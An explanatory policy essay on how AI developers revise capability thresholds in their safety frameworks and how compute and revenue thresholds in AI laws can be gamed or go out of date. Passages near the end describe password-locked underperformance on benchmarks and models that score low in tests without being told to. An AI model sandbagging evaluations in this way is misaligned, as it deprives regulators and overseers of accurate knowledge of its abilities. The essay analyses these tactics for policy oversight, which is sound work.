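### Revisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

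Anthropic has revised its policy more often. It keeps a public log with reasons for its changes and marked-up copies of several versions (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

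Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* describes Google DeepMind's change but wrongly credits the framework to OpenAI. The two companies had access to much the same public research but made opposite decisions about a similar risk, so the evidence alone probably did not determine those decisions.

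### New evidence or convenience

Several revisions had a respectable reason and also made life easier for the company.

| Change | Company's explanation | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | Rushed tests are worse | It had just missed a deadline by three days |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer tracked | The harm does not meet its definition of severe | One category fewer to test |
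| Anthropic, May 2025: a security standard excludes more kinds of insider | A minor revision | The standard first applied to a model eight days later |
| Anthropic, April 2026: "doubling" means faster progress, not more productive researchers | Readers had found the wording unclear | The threshold is harder to reach |

The last change matters because researchers can become more productive without progress speeding up as much. Suppose AI doubles the work each researcher gets done, but a shortage of computing power holds progress to 1.3 times its old pace. The company would meet the threshold if it is measured by researcher productivity, but not if it is measured by the pace of progress. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

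Some details count against the suspicious reading. Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline, and in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. OpenAI had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release, so it did not need to drop the category to release o1. Dropping it did remove a limit that later models might have reached.

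The two motives would be easier to tell apart if records showed when staff first saw the relevant test results, when someone proposed the change, and who objected. Marked-up copies show the new wording, but not what the people who wrote it already knew. A company that changes a threshold before testing the model it might affect deserves less suspicion than one that changes it a week after the results arrive.

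A company could also classify its recent models under both the old and the new wording, much as FFT Education Datalab recalculated England's 2014 exam results under the old rules. If three models cross the old threshold and none crosses the new one, readers can see the effect of the change even if they can't tell why the company made it. An outside reviewer with access to dated test results could check the company's account.

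Discouraging revision altogether would be a mistake. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, applies Goodhart's law to AI tests. It recommends periodic independent reviews and a sunset clause in every major evaluation framework, so that a test lapses unless someone shows that it still works. Fixed review dates would also make it harder for a company to time a revision to suit a model that was about to cross a threshold.

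### Faster research, expected or observed

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been especially hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

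Anthropic's new threshold covers AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

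Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated from internal company data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

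METR's estimate measures something different from the observed doubling in the policy. METR compared recent progress with a later period than the policy's 2018 to 2024, and it looked at well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns AI capabilities in general. METR also did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, and AI accounts for 7 of the extra 10. AI has then raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

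Acting on an expected speed-up gives a company time to prepare safeguards, but outsiders cannot check the forecast until later. In this case they also could not see much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

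In October METR had also reviewed Anthropic's judgement that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals it did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

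OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is much higher than a doubling of the rate of progress. A model meets it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing generational improvements for several months in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. If an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes 10, the rate of progress has doubled, but OpenAI's second test would require the advance to take four weeks. Two companies with equally fast research could therefore report different results if one used a doubling as its threshold and the other used OpenAI's test.

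### Computation and revenue

Developers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

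| Law | Training computation | Company revenue | What counts toward the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | All work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the strictest duties | The original training, later fine-tuning and other material modifications |
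| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | Close to California's rule |

Modifying a model can take it over the threshold. If the developer in the example adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations of further training, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁵. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a different company that modifies the model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. In this example, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company has a reason to stay just below that amount. California does not set a fraction of this kind.

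The revenue threshold spares smaller companies the cost of the strictest rules, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that earned $480 million in 2026 would be exempt from those rules throughout 2027, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting itself up.

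### Obeying the letter of the law

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways companies might escape duties under the AI Act without breaking it. The paper borrows the word "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. It includes a tactic only if it complies with the Act's wording, runs against its purpose and saves the company money or trouble.

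Some tactics aim to take a product outside the Act. For example, a company could have a person pass on an AI system's advice and argue that the system has no autonomy. Other tactics exploit exemptions, for instance by presenting commercial work as scientific research. A third group moves a product into a category with lighter duties. The Act treats many educational systems as high-risk, so a company might sell a teaching tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

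Yew and colleagues suggest several ways a developer could avoid the "systemic risk" category. It could choose benchmarks that make its model look less capable, or train the model to do badly on them unless someone enters a password. It could get under 10²⁵ operations by *distillation*, using a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well. Or it could spread training over so many devices that it had an excuse for not knowing the total.

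These are possibilities, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documentation of companies using them under the new law. They rely partly on precedents from other industries. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create unregulated crops with similar qualities.

The incentive to stay under the threshold may also be weak for the largest developers. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training is unlikely to accept a worse model to save that much, though it might to avoid delays or scrutiny. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose one. The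 AI Act threshold is therefore less rigid than the Pakistani tax brackets, where one more rupee raised the tax on a person's whole income.

### When the threshold goes out of date

Developers also distil models because small ones are cheaper to run. A model may therefore fall just under 10²⁵ operations for reasons unrelated to the law, and the threshold can lose its usefulness even if nobody tries to avoid it.

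*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules that use a stand-in for what lawmakers care about, such as training computation for dangerous ability. Such a rule is *underinclusive* if it misses cases it should cover and *overinclusive* if it covers cases it should not. As training gets cheaper, a compute threshold can become both. The cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

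If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 5 × 10²⁴ in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would let more developers exceed the threshold with models that were no longer unusually dangerous.

The United States had this problem with its export limits on supercomputers. In 1991 the limits covered machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000 the government had raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. Buyers could by then link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but this kind of limit stayed in force until 2006.

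Nvidia has designed AI chips around an export threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. A year later the government announced a ban on those too, and it took effect in less than a week. The commerce secretary warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia had changed the chips as well as their names, so this was more than reclassification, but the new chips were still useful for training advanced AI.

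Nobody appears to have published evidence that AI models cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Developers often keep secret how much computation they use for training, and an outside estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ from 1.1 × 10²⁵. Few models come close to either threshold, so even perfect data might not show a clear cluster.

If researchers found many models below a threshold, they would have to rule out cheaper training as the cause. Cheaper training should spread models over a wide range, while avoidance should bunch them just below the threshold. A change in the law would be a better test. If the EU raised its threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, developers who had been avoiding the old one would train larger models, while those who chose small models to save money would have no reason to change.

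The Institute for Law & AI's article recommends that lawmakers state the purpose of a threshold, review it often and let agencies update it quickly. California has adopted part of this approach. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend changes.

### Limiting capabilities or limiting the report

No one seems to have proposed a maximum number of capability categories. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track, but any number of risks could meet them. Under a fixed maximum, tracking one risk could mean leaving out another, just as counting one pupil's pass could exclude another's under the school caps. With a limit of three, OpenAI could not start tracking nuclear capabilities unless it stopped tracking something else, such as cybersecurity, even if both had become more dangerous.

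A limit on the growth of capabilities would constrain what developers build, whereas a cap on categories would constrain only what they report. OpenAI slowed the development of new abilities when it paused training in the summer of 2026, but dropping persuasion from its framework did not change how persuasive its models were. According to Transformer, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require a limit on capability growth, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

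The distinction becomes less clear if a regulator enforces a growth limit through test scores. Suppose developers may raise their score on a standard test by at most 10 points a year, and one company's next model would gain 15. The company could stop training early. It could also finish the model, use it internally and release a weaker version that gained only 10 points. Or it could choose test settings that lowered the full model's measured gain to 10. Only stopping early would prevent the company from having the stronger model. A model may also underperform in tests without anyone telling it to, so a low score does not prove that it lacks an ability.

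A regulator could instead limit the computation a company uses for training each year, which is harder to disguise because it requires chips and electricity. But if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to halve every year to hold that company's best models at the same level.
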